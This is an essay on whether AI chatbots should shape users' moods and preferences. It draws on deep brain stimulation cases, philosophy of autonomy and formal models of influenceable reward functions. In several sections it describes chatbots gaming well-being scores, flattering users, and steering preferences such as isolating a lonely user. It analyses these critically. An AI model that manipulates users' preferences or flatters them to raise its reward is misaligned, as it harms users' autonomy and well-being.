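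Anthropic gives its model Claude more room for judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. It accepts a user's reliance on Claude if the user would endorse that reliance on reflection. These written standards guide training but do not reduce flourishing to a score.

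Companies can also collect evidence over several months. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports that Anthropic surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) reports that people's well-being tended to be more closely related to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. This correlation cannot establish that deliberate use makes people better off, but it suggests that minutes of use are a poor proxy for well-being.

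### Gaming a well-being score

A critic may reply that a well-being score is still a proxy, and that a system trained hard enough on it will find ways to raise it without improving anyone's life. For instance, a chatbot could increase someone's life satisfaction by persuading her to expect less. A longer horizon might make this worse, because training on her satisfaction in week eight rewards slowly lowering her standards over two months, which training that grades each reply separately does not.

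Hindsight also doesn't correct mistakes that people never discover. Anthropic examined Claude conversations that users had rated and found that those with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up at a higher rate than usual. The rate fell below usual when users appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgment or against their own values. But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still gave good ratings.

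Liang and colleagues have a partial answer. In their method, the simulated outcome can come from a model that isn't given the chatbot's reply, so the chatbot gains nothing by being too optimistic. This works for facts about a television, but less well when the outcome is the user's own opinion of her life, which the chatbot has been helping to form for eight weeks.

Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already train on proxies, such as engagement, that shape people's lives without anyone auditing the results. They propose training on several goals at once, including truthfulness and the user's agency, with explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. They also suggest using follow-up surveys first for evaluation, and for training only once researchers have validated them. This last suggestion seems the most useful, because a measure used only to check models is under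 much less optimization pressure than one that models are trained to raise. Because the surveys would still ask about people's private lives, they want participation to be voluntary and data collection to be kept to a minimum.

### Deciding what counts

Someone must also choose what the survey asks. Anderson and colleagues propose established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers relationships, meaning and accomplishment as well as positive emotion. One aspect of well-being can improve while another worsens. Someone who leaves a secure job to paint might find more meaning in life but feel more anxious, and no statistical method can determine whether her life has improved. In the survey that Faisal describes, Anthropic asked about life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. A hedonist would object that none of these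 measures how people feel.

Anthropic calls it an open question what good guidance from an AI means and how to measure it, and OpenAI acknowledges that deciding what is helpful involves value judgments that greater intelligence alone will not resolve. Anderson and colleagues propose that a chatbot base its challenges to users on goals the users have stated. This makes a company less likely to impose its own idea of a good life, but people sometimes state goals that are bad for them. The chatbot then needs some other standard, or it must help them pursue those goals.

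Other people's interests also complicate the choice. A confrontational message might satisfy the user but make her sister miserable. Anderson and colleagues want the objective to include constraints on harm to others, damage to people's shared understanding of the facts, and differences in which groups of users the system agrees with or challenges.

### Opting in and overriding

Paternalism is overriding or steering people's choices for their own good. Anderson and colleagues try to avoid it by having users pick the chatbot's role. A *concierge* does what the user asks, a *collaborator* thinks a problem through with her, and a *coach* challenges her. Whenever the chatbot disagrees, it must briefly explain why, and the user can overrule it, change the goal or switch roles.

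This answers most of the charge when an adult understands the coach and chooses it. She has asked for disagreement, much as people hire a personal trainer to make them do exercises they would otherwise skip. The answer doesn't work for policies that apply to everyone. Claude attends to long-term flourishing as part of its ordinary behavior, so Anthropic cannot say that each user opted in and has to rely on restraint instead. Askell and colleagues want Claude to voice its concerns and then respect the user's decisions about her own life, though they admit that balancing well-being against autonomy is difficult.

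Defaults, labels and menu design can also influence whether people opt in. Anderson and colleagues concede this and want companies to have these features audited. Their mode would watch for signs of trouble such as lost sleep, rising distress or repeated requests for reassurance, and might respond by slowing the conversation or suggesting outside support. A user who signed up for help with her career may not have expected that, and her sister didn't agree to anything. The people who most need to be challenged may also be the least likely to ask for it.

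The override creates its own problem. A user who chose the coach while calm in January can switch to the concierge at two in the morning in March, when she most wants to hear that he is probably busy. If the system lets her switch, she loses the benefit she signed up for, but if it refuses, she loses the control that made the mode acceptable. Anderson and colleagues would let her switch.

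## The case for letting people set their own mood

Anderson and colleagues would let a user drop the coach at two in the morning because they think the decision is hers. Some people would apply the same principle to mood in general. They think a machine may calm, cheer or even sadden an adult who asks for it, and that it should aim for the mood she chose, whatever a theory of well-being implies about that mood.

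John Stuart Mill wrote the best-known statement of the principle in *On Liberty* (1859), where he held that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies and minds. He limited this to adults and to conduct that does not harm others. He argued this partly because even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can.

Legal scholars and activists have since developed the idea into a proposed right, *cognitive liberty*. Wrye Sententia, who helped popularize the term in the early 2000s, took it to include control over one's own brain chemistry. The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Nita Farahany treat it as a right to self-determination over one's mind, under which people may alter their own minds by means they choose and others need their consent to do so. A company that secretly trained a chatbot to keep its users cheerful would violate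 this right even if every user enjoyed the result.

Most adults already manage their moods with music, drink, drugs or meditation. A 2019 essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics center at DePauw University, asks why an electrical jolt should count as unnatural if chocolate and exercise do not. People also want different moods for different reasons. A widow may want to stay sad on the anniversary of her husband's death, and a sprinter may want to be nervous before a race. A machine that maximized pleasantness would work against both, but one that followed their instructions wouldn't need a theory of well-being. In LUCID's music recommender, for example, listeners could set the weights on pleasantness and arousal themselves.

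Wine wears off, though, so people are sober when they decide the next day whether to drink again, while an implant can run for years without a sober interval. The comparison with wine therefore supports a right to try a mood more strongly than a right to stay in it.

### Two patients who asked to feel happier

Doctors have already had to answer such requests from patients with *deep brain stimulation* (DBS), in which implanted electrodes stimulate a region of the brain. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* recounts a case from Tübingen, Germany, that the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues published in 2012. The patient, a 33-year-old man, had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, and they had worked rather well. When the battery needed replacing, Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness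 and anxiety from 1 to 10.

| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | roughly normal | roughly normal |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man compared the feeling to being high on drugs, and at 5 he was close to losing control of it. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which would also use less battery power. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting because he felt he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks.

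Synofzik refused. He told the man that permanent rapture might be unhealthy, and that people should leave room for their moods to move both ways so that good events can still feel good. In their paper, he and his colleagues wrote that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants it, as patients do not calibrate their own pacemakers either. They did not consider it necessarily unethical to raise happiness with electricity, but they objected that nobody had shown it to be beneficial, while the system costs about $20,000 and the surgery and hospital care another $50,000 to $100,000. The man gave in, but he soon stopped coming to his checkups.

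The cost argument has little force in his case, since he already had the implant and a higher voltage would only have drained a $5,000 battery faster. The pacemaker comparison is also weak, because few patients can tell what rhythm their heart needs, whereas Synofzik had to rely on this man's own ratings to find a suitable setting. The man had found 5 volts too much, so he was not simply asking for as much as possible, and he made his request in a roughly normal mood. The better reason for caution is that he had felt the higher settings only during a test, so neither he nor Synofzik knew how several weeks at those settings would affect him.

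Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses a case that Damiaan Denys, a psychiatrist who pioneered deep brain stimulation for mental disorders, described to a newspaper. A young Dutch woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder found that her compulsions did not diminish after the operation, but at certain settings she suddenly felt very happy. She asked Denys to leave the device as it was because she finally felt well. He replied that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and he switched it off.

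Whether the woman was better off with the device on is a separate question from whether happiness is a doctor's business. Schermer approaches it using the philosopher Wayne Sumner's account of well-being, on which a person's life goes well if she finds it satisfying, knows its real conditions and judges it by her own values. Schermer thinks that once the woman understood that the current caused her mood and that her compulsions still disabled her, she would probably have concluded that her life had not really improved. But Schermer admits that the woman might have preferred being disabled and happy to being disabled and miserable. If that was her informed judgment, the stimulation did improve her well-being, but in Denys's account of the conversation, nobody tries to find out whether it was.

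Schermer still thinks Denys was probably justified. Respect for autonomy protects patients from treatment they do not want, but it doesn't oblige a doctor to give them whatever they ask for. Cognitive liberty doesn't by itself entitle anyone to help either. But the patient in these cases already has the device in her head, and the clinic controls its settings. Unless she can go to another doctor, a refusal to help has much the same effect as a ban.

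### When the device has changed the person asking

The woman made her request while she was under the settings she wanted to keep. The current was affecting her mood, so it may also have affected her view of whether that mood was worth having.

Such changes can be abrupt. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man with electrodes in a brain region that surgeons often target in Parkinson's disease. On a mood questionnaire where lower scores are better, he scored 43 before his doctors added stimulation on the left side and −4 afterward. He felt ecstatic, paced the room and grabbed an examiner by the leg. When the doctors restored his usual settings, his score rose to 46. He never rated his excitement above 5 out of 10, which is a reason to doubt that people are always the best judges of their own state.

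Legal tests of competence catch only some of these cases. Meier and D'Sa (2025) explain in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* that in England and Wales a patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. A very happy person may well be able to do all of this. Meier and D'Sa imagine a woman called Ruth, who has bowel cancer and is legally competent whether her Parkinson's implant is on or off. When the implant is on, it lowers her mood, and she prefers a simple operation that leaves the cancer in place. When it is off, she would rather risk a harder operation that might remove the cancer.

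Schermer follows the philosopher David DeGrazia, and also Bublitz and the legal scholar Reinhard Merkel, in holding that a person's judgment after the change should count, rather than before it. The person must identify with their new outlook and understand how it came about, and nobody may have forced or tricked them into it. Merkel has also co-written a book that takes the opposite view, that only approval beforehand counts.

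If approval afterward is sufficient, a device that makes people content enough will nearly always get it. Understanding the cause doesn't help much, because someone can know that a current is making her happy and be delighted about it. But if only approval beforehand counts, people have to evaluate a state they have never been in, often while seriously ill. *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain*, based on interviews with six depressed patients and five caregivers, reports that people often choose deep brain stimulation (DBS) in desperation and hopelessness, which can itself undermine informed consent. So we can't assume that patients' judgment is neutral before stimulation.

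### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to ask patients for their decision with their deep brain stimulation (DBS) device on and again with it off. Meier and D'Sa want clinicians to offer this when DBS patients make decisions about other treatment, since most of the psychological effects of stimulation fade within a few hours of switching it off. If the answers differ, clinicians could follow the one from the patient's usual state, the latest one or the earliest one. They could also show the patient a verbatim record of the reasons she gave in the other state and ask her to reconsider, or revise the options until she chooses the same one in both states.

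Deferring to what a patient prefers in her usual state makes sense for Ruth, who will probably live with the result of her operation in that state. It makes less sense when the decision is about the setting itself, because the rule then favors whatever setting is already running. Showing patients their earlier reasons seems fairer, but it takes a lot of clinicians' time, and a patient whose preferences still differ between the two states has no third state in which to choose between them. Revising the options looks more promising for mood, since clinicians can adjust a stimulator in small steps. Denys's patient might have agreed, both on and off stimulation, to keep the happy settings for a month while his team looked for ones that also reduced her compulsions.

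Meier and D'Sa consider their method less suitable for psychiatric implants because switching off the device could return a patient to extreme distress or make them a danger to themselves or others. They also insist that a competent patient may refuse to have the settings changed for the test.

Glannon's *Stimulating brains, altering minds* discusses a 62-year-old man from the Netherlands with advanced Parkinson's disease whom deep brain stimulation had made manic. He ran up serious debts and became incompetent to decide about his treatment. With the stimulation off, he could think clearly but could not get out of bed. In that state, he chose to have it turned back on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. His choice would have troubled Mill, who argued that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom does not include the freedom to give up one's freedom.

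Glannon compares the man's decision to an advance directive. Unlike patients with dementia, who lose the capacity to decide gradually and permanently, this man would lose it immediately and could regain it whenever his doctors switched off the current. Glannon therefore thinks the doctors had to offer to stop the stimulation later and ask him again. If he turned down that offer in advance while competent, they would have to respect his refusal.

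Advance instructions protect a person's considered wishes from a state that might distort them, but they can also prevent her from acting on what she has learned since. They are also of limited use for milder changes. English law gives priority to a competent patient's latest decision, so a patient who was happy but still competent could cancel her earlier instruction.

A cooling-off period is less drastic, but how well it works depends on the person's state while waiting. Synofzik's patient could have spent a month at 3 volts and then asked again, and a repeated request would have been decent evidence of a settled preference. Denys would have learned much less from a month at the happy settings, because the current would have been influencing the woman throughout, and waiting with the device off would have made her miserable for a month.

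Fixed limits would let patients adjust their mood within an agreed range without negotiating every change. Upper limits make the most sense when the electrodes stimulate reward circuits, since patients have sometimes stimulated themselves compulsively. It is hard to decide where to put the limit, especially if the device enforces it automatically. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020), one researcher worries that a device could mistake a patient's joy at a family wedding for hypomania, a milder form of mania, and make the patient depressed again.

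Patients can also keep the ability to overrule the device at any time. In some trials, they carry a controller that switches the implant from automatic adjustment to conventional stimulation. This protects people from moods they dislike and has few drawbacks, although a depressed patient might use it to stop a treatment that would have helped. It doesn't help someone who likes the mood too much to end it or doesn't notice that the device has changed anything. A researcher interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues suggested that devices could alert patients before adjusting themselves, so that patients could override the change.

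These remedies fail in different circumstances, so combining them makes sense. A patient could try a setting for a limited time, go back to the old one if that is safe, and then choose between them, while keeping the veto. Eight patients with Parkinson's disease did something similar in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*. They spent two weeks on continuous stimulation and two on stimulation that adjusted automatically, and six then chose to stay on the automatic kind. They knew which kind they were getting, so their expectations may have affected the choice, but each had tried both.

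### What patients and researchers report

Concern about altering people's minds may seem misplaced when the alternative is severe depression. Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, argue that deep brain stimulation is more likely to restore a depressed patient's autonomy than to undermine it. They rely on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's theory that we act freely when we act on the desires we want to act on. A depressed man may wholeheartedly want to get up, go to work and see his friends, yet stay in bed. If stimulation gets him out of bed, he is acting more autonomously than before.

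Beeker and colleagues also think most depressed patients can consent to the operation. They cite research on depressed inpatients that found impaired understanding in 5.4% and impaired reasoning in 7.6%. Exceptions include a woman who accepted electroconvulsive therapy because she hoped to be the one patient in 3,000 whom it kills.

In *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, another study, with six patients and five caregivers, patients whom DBS had helped felt reconnected with the person they were before the illness, though still far from their ideal self. This supports Beeker and colleagues' argument, but the sample is tiny. They found no systematic studies of autonomy under DBS, so they relied partly on case reports about Parkinson's disease. Two of the three researchers also disclosed funding or fees from companies that make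 stimulators.

Their argument is strongest for treatment that relieves an illness that stops people from doing what they want. It gives much less support to someone who is already functioning and would like to feel happier. Frankfurt's test is also hard to apply if the electrical current changes which desires a person wants to act on, because the test measures her behavior against those desires.

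Researchers who work on the devices are more worried. Muñoz and colleagues interviewed 23 of them, nearly all involved in trials of adaptive deep brain stimulation. Concerns about informed consent and patients' understanding were raised by 74%, about automatic adjustment and programming by 65%, and about patients' autonomy and control by 57%. Some wanted patients to be able to override the device, while others feared that patients would misuse control over stimulation of the reward system. One wondered whether anyone can properly consent to a treatment that changes from moment to moment.

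Patients seem to worry less about this. Outram, Muñoz and colleagues (2021), in *Patient, Caregiver, and Decliner Perspectives on Whether to Enroll*, interviewed 21 patients in adaptive DBS trials, 20 caregivers and 10 people who had declined to take part. Automatic adjustment was not among the reasons they gave for joining or refusing. Seven of the ten decliners cited practical problems such as distance, and five mentioned that the technology was new. Some participants were reassured that doctors could turn off the adaptive part and leave them with ordinary DBS.

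This doesn't show that people would be equally unconcerned about a machine that adjusts their mood. Outram and colleagues asked about the decision to enroll, and people may have given only their main reasons. Five of the 21 patients had obsessive-compulsive disorder, and the rest had movement disorders or Tourette syndrome. A researcher in Muñoz and colleagues' study imagined a patient saying that a tremor "doesn't represent me", and thought that mood was much closer to a person's sense of self.

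*Using brain-computer interfaces* summarizes a study in which Klein and colleagues asked 15 people with ordinary deep brain stimulation (DBS) implants about closed-loop versions. Some welcomed the idea, while others were ambivalent or opposed it in principle. Some hoped to express themselves better, others feared a distorted sense of self, and participants said it was hard to understand all the risks. Muñoz and colleagues also cite a 2016 finding by Klein that most DBS patients would rather have clinicians control the settings. Defenders of self-rule can accept this, because letting a trusted doctor decide is also a choice. But the finding suggests that many people don't want to manage their own mood settings, at least on a brain implant.

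### What a chatbot user consents to

A patient with a deep brain stimulation (DBS) implant knows she has it, and her doctors are supposed to explain what it may do to her. A chatbot user typically accepts terms of service without learning what the company trained the model to optimize, and she may not know that the training rewards replies that make her feel good. The company can also change the training later. When OpenAI's 2025 update made GPT-4o more flattering, users had not asked for or agreed to this.

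Consent is even harder to apply to effects that build up over months. Suppose a divorced man starts talking to a companion chatbot in the spring because his evenings are lonely. By autumn he finds his friends tiring in comparison and has stopped calling them. He chose every conversation, but that doesn't mean he consented to the overall change. He may say he is happy with the arrangement, but by then the conversations have helped form the judgment he is using.

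Closing the app would not bring back his spring preferences within hours. A few weeks without the chatbot might give him some distance, although he could spend them missing it. He could also reread what he wrote in the spring about what he wanted from it, much as Meier and D'Sa would show patients their earlier reasons. This would take far less work than in a hospital because the transcripts already exist. But he should pick the passages himself, because a company that profits from his conversations has a reason to choose flattering ones.

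A short delay could help the user who wants to swap her challenging coach for a more compliant chatbot at two in the morning. If she had agreed to the delay in advance, the switch could take effect after breakfast. She would still choose the chatbot's role, and she could end the conversation immediately. The delay might annoy her, but it restricts her much less than letting the coach overrule her permanently.

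For consent to mean much, the company would have to tell users which feelings the system is trained to change, in what direction, and what it is rewarded for. The company would have to ask for consent again whenever any of this changed, and also after some months of use, when people know better how the chatbot affects them. Most people won't read a long document about training, but they could understand a label such as "trained to calm you down" or "trained to keep you talking".

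A system that accurately describes the moods it offers can still undermine users' choices if the company trains it on how satisfied they are with those choices. The system could then raise its score by steering users toward moods that are easy to produce. Designers who want to respect users' choices therefore have to make sure that the system doesn't raise its score by changing what users choose.

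## The case for requiring endorsement on reflection

Because an AI system can influence the choices it is meant to follow, some people want a stricter condition. They would let a system change how someone feels only if that person would approve of the change after informed and unpressured thought. This leaves the decision with her rather than with whoever writes a well-being questionnaire, without treating every passing wish as her decision.

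### Wanting one's own wants

The underlying idea comes from a 1971 paper by Harry Frankfurt, whose theory Beeker and colleagues applied to depressed patients. People have first-order desires, such as the desire for a cigarette, and second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a second-order *volition* as wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

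Frankfurt illustrated this with three drug addicts. One hates his craving and doesn't want to act on it. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. The third is glad to be addicted. If his craving faded, he would do whatever it took to get it back, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains.

Emotional reactions can conflict with second-order desires. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that some people have racist or sexist instincts they wish they did not have. A system that learns only from these people's immediate reactions cannot learn that they have this wish.

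The willing addict passes Frankfurt's test even if his dealer talked him into being willing. Dworkin's *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) addresses this by adding a condition about history. A person is autonomous only if she identifies with the influences that motivate her and came to do so through a process that meets certain standards, which deception and hypnosis clearly violate.

Wayne Sumner, whose account of well-being Schermer applied to the Dutch patient, similarly holds that happiness counts toward well-being only if it is informed and autonomous. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008) quotes him on the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife who say they are satisfied with their lives. Sumner suspects that exploitation or indoctrination has lowered the standards by which they judge, and that they never had the chance to form values of their own. He doesn't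 think they have their facts wrong.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called preferences of a related kind *adaptive*. The title refers to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox doesn't notice his desires changing, so Elster distinguished his case from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. A companion chatbot could have either effect. A lonely man might think hard about his life and decide that he prefers his own company, or he might simply stop wanting friends because the chatbot is always available and they are not.

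Petersen objects to Sumner's theory with the case of a stranger who points a gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy, so your terror rested on a false belief. Sumner's theory seems to imply that nobody can say you were badly off during those ten seconds unless you learn the truth and decide that you were, which is hard to believe. The objection is much less damaging to a rule about machines, because we can forbid a system to cause feelings that people would not endorse and still accept that misery counts when it is unendorsed.

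### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, gives a reason not to judge a system by how many of a person's desires it satisfies. He asks you to imagine that he injects you with an addictive drug. Every morning, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire becomes unpleasant only if you leave it unsatisfied for an hour, and the dose feels neither good nor bad. He promises you an ample supply for life.

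Parfit imagines getting you addicted to a drug and giving you a dose every day. If we weight each of your desires by its strength, add up the satisfied ones and subtract the unsatisfied ones, he has made your life better, because the 365 very strong desires you satisfy each year outweigh your one mild, permanent wish not to be an addict. Parfit thinks this conclusion is plainly wrong.

Parfit shows that we can't avoid this result by ignoring any desire that the person would rather not have. Someone in agony strongly wants it to stop, and she would rather not have that desire, because on Parfit's view a sensation that she didn't mind would not be painful. If we ignored her desire, we would have to say that the agony isn't bad for her. Parfit instead counts only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Globally, you would prefer not to be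 addicted, both before the first injection and afterward.

A chatbot company could do something similar by giving its users a craving for a goodnight message and then always sending one. The 2026 paper *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* argues that satisfying a preference that a system has induced is not equivalent to the flourishing that comes with an informed, reflectively endorsed and revisable commitment. Requiring that the commitment be revisable adds to Parfit's test, because an assistant might faithfully serve a goal that its user endorses while making it harder and harder for her to change her mind.

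In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood defends the simple sum. Heathwood argues that on Parfit's theory of pleasure, an experience you want while you are having it is pleasant, so the injections must be pleasant after all. Heathwood also compares a harmless daily pleasure with a guaranteed supply to morning coffee, and the wish to be rid of it to the guilt that someone with a strict religious upbringing feels about innocent pleasures. Heathwood has a point, because not all disapproval is wise. But Parfit stipulates that the supply is guaranteed, while the company that sends the goodnight messages can raise its prices or shut down.

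Heathwood also describes a billionaire who offers you a *Brand-New Life*. You would move to a city that doesn't appeal to you, take up a career that doesn't interest you and never see your family again. A pill would gradually make you want all of this, and far more of your desires would be satisfied than if you refused. Heathwood thinks that accepting would make you better off but that you would still refuse, and doesn't consider refusing irrational. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post about a similar pill, argues that taking it could be worse for someone who wants to honor the attachments she has now. Both positions imply that if a person can reasonably refuse such a change, an AI system should not make it without asking her.

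### Which self should the system serve?

Engineers usually represent what a person wants as a fixed *reward function*, which assigns a number to each thing a system might do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let this function change over time, partly because of what the system does. Their model has five parts:

- $S$ is the set of possible states of the world, and $s_t$ is the state at time $t$.
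- $\Theta$ is the set of possible cognitive states of the person, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions. Her cognitive state at time $t$ is $\theta_t$.
- $A$ is the set of actions the system can take, and $a_t$ is the one it takes at time $t$.
- $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next pair $(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$, given $s_t$, $\theta_t$ and $a_t$.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is how good the step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ through action $a_t$ seems to a person in cognitive state $\theta$.

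Over $H$ steps, the system looks for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

It is hard to decide which $\theta$ to use. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later showing at +100. If Bob's score at each moment is what counts, the system does best by converting him whenever it has three or more steps.

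Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which we can apply to a companion chatbot. Suppose a nurse works nights and talks to the chatbot during the day, when her friends are busy. Over some months, it makes her content with solitude. We score a month of her new life against a month without the chatbot, which counts as zero. At the start, the nurse would score the change at −4 because she values her friends. Afterward, she would score it at +5. Had she never used the chatbot, she would have grown a little fonder of her own company and would score the change at −2.

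Some of the objectives also depend on timing, so suppose her outlook takes three months to shift and she rates each of those months −4.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | May the chatbot make the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The earlier self, throughout | No (−4 a month) |
| Final reward | The later self, throughout | Yes (+5 a month) |
| Real-time reward | Whoever she is each month | Yes, if the total covers six months or more |
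| Myopic reward | The present self, for the next step only | No |
| Natural shifts reward | The self who would have developed without the system | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | Whoever she is each month, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | No, whatever the scores |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers name | Depends on whom they name |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, none of whom may do worse than without the system | No |

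A simpler rule requiring both the earlier and later self to agree would also block the change. The real-time total turns positive in the sixth month, when three months at +5 outweigh three at −4.

Most of the objectives in the table favor protecting the nurse, but the two under which the nurse's chatbot may go ahead, the final reward and the real-time reward, are the closest to existing training. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to the final reward, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. They liken training recommenders by reinforcement learning to the real-time reward.

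Always deferring to the earlier self can also cause harm. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet. His assistant encourages him until he becomes one, and he then hates it. Under the initial reward, the assistant should keep encouraging him, because only his original preferences count. A therapy chatbot that deferred to the earlier self could likewise encourage a client's unhealthy patterns of thought because he approved of them on the first day.

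### Kanwal and Tran's conditions

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, keep an objective but limit how the system may pursue it. At each time $t$, they track the state of the world $x_t$, the person's preferences $\theta_t$ and beliefs about the world $b_t$, the system's action $a_t$, and the design of the interaction $m_t$, such as how a screen frames the options. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of these from time 0 to the final time $T$. Nobody can directly observe the person's true well-being over the trajectory, $R^\star(\tau)$, so the system tries to raise its estimate, $\hat R^\star(\tau)$. It may use a policy $\pi$ only if $\pi$ meets five conditions.

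*Reflective endorsement* requires that

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole trajectory when she judges it by her final preferences $\theta_T$. It is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative. Each $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the designers set.

*Inner coherence* concerns conflict among what Kanwal and Tran call layers of preference, namely momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. It requires that

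$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

where $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how much the layers disagree in the situation $s_t$, which here means $x_t$ and $b_t$ together, and $\gamma$ is again a discount factor.

*Bounded influence* is their condition against manipulation. It compares the person's expected preferences under the policy with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as minimal intervention:

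$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an expected value, $d$ is a measure of distance, $B$ is a budget for total influence and $\delta_{\max}$ caps the gap at any one time. Kanwal and Tran describe this cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap, so it could allow a small but sudden change. Because the formula compares averages, a chatbot equally likely to make people more reclusive or more sociable might show no gap.

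*Epistemic integrity* requires that the system not make people's factual errors worse:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(b^{(j)}_{t+1})\big] \le \mathcal{E}(b^{(j)}_t)$$

for every belief $b^{(j)}$ that influences her preferences, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the error. Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreements.

*Empowerment under uncertainty*, which has no formula of its own, requires that the less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it favors policies that keep that person's options open.

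The nurse's chatbot easily meets the endorsement condition, because the change scores +5 under her final preferences. It could also meet the coherence condition by changing her thoroughly. If she liked being alone but still valued close friendship, the layers would conflict, but the chatbot could remove the conflict by eroding that value too, without telling her anything false. Bounded influence and empowerment are more likely to protect her, because her preferences have moved far from where they would have been and her neglected friends may not come back. But whether the chatbot passes depends on the tolerances, the budget, the distance measure and the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave for others to choose.

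### When the system produces the endorsement

A chatbot that helps to form $\theta_T$ influences the standard used to judge it. Brain stimulation raises the same problem for consent.

Even without manipulation, later approval may be uninformative. Parfit imagines choosing between an evening at a party and one at home with *King Lear*, and supposes that he would never regret either choice. If lack of regret showed that he had made the better choice, each evening would have been better than the other. Similarly, a company might find that nine in ten users are glad of how its chatbot has changed them, but they could have been just as glad if it had changed them in the opposite direction.

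Parfit answers by comparing how strongly he would approve in each case. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read *King Lear*, reading was better. A company could do something similar by randomly assigning users to different versions of its chatbot and comparing how strongly each group endorses the result. This works only if the versions are equally good at making people glad, and a company would be tempted to train its chatbot to get better at that.

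A better reply is to use endorsement only to check the system, not to train it, much as Anderson and colleagues would at first use well-being surveys. Even then, the system may produce approval as a side effect of pursuing something else.

The check should also depend on judgments that the system has not shaped. Like the divorced man with his companion chatbot, the nurse could stop using the system for a few weeks and reread what she first wanted from it. A friend or therapist could tell her what they have noticed. They may be wrong, and a friend who misses her has a stake in the answer, though a different one from the company's. A separate AI system could compare her early and recent messages and point out that she no longer mentions anybody by name. That system would need to come from a different developer and not be rewarded for her satisfaction. Even then, agreement between two language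 models would be weak evidence, since they tend to make the same mistakes about emotion.

The nurse should also know how the change came about. In Sumner's theory, someone is well informed when no further information would change how she judges her life. Suppose she learns that the company trained the chatbot to lengthen conversations and that most users see less of their friends after six months. If she changes her mind, her earlier approval was not informed. If she still approves, her approval carries some weight, although the chatbot may have left her unable to care about what she has learned.

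### Therapy and education

Suppose a man is afraid to leave his flat, and a chatbot coaxes him outside, one street farther each week. At first he dreads this and scores the change at −4. After he recovers, he scores it at +5. Without the chatbot, he would have settled into staying home and scored the same change at −2.

The man's scores are the same as the nurse's, so with the same timing, every rule in the table that depends on the scores gives the same verdict for both. Yet most people would want to protect the nurse and let the man recover. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that telling a different story about the same mathematical structure can change how we feel about the influence, so the structure alone may not determine what the system ought to do.

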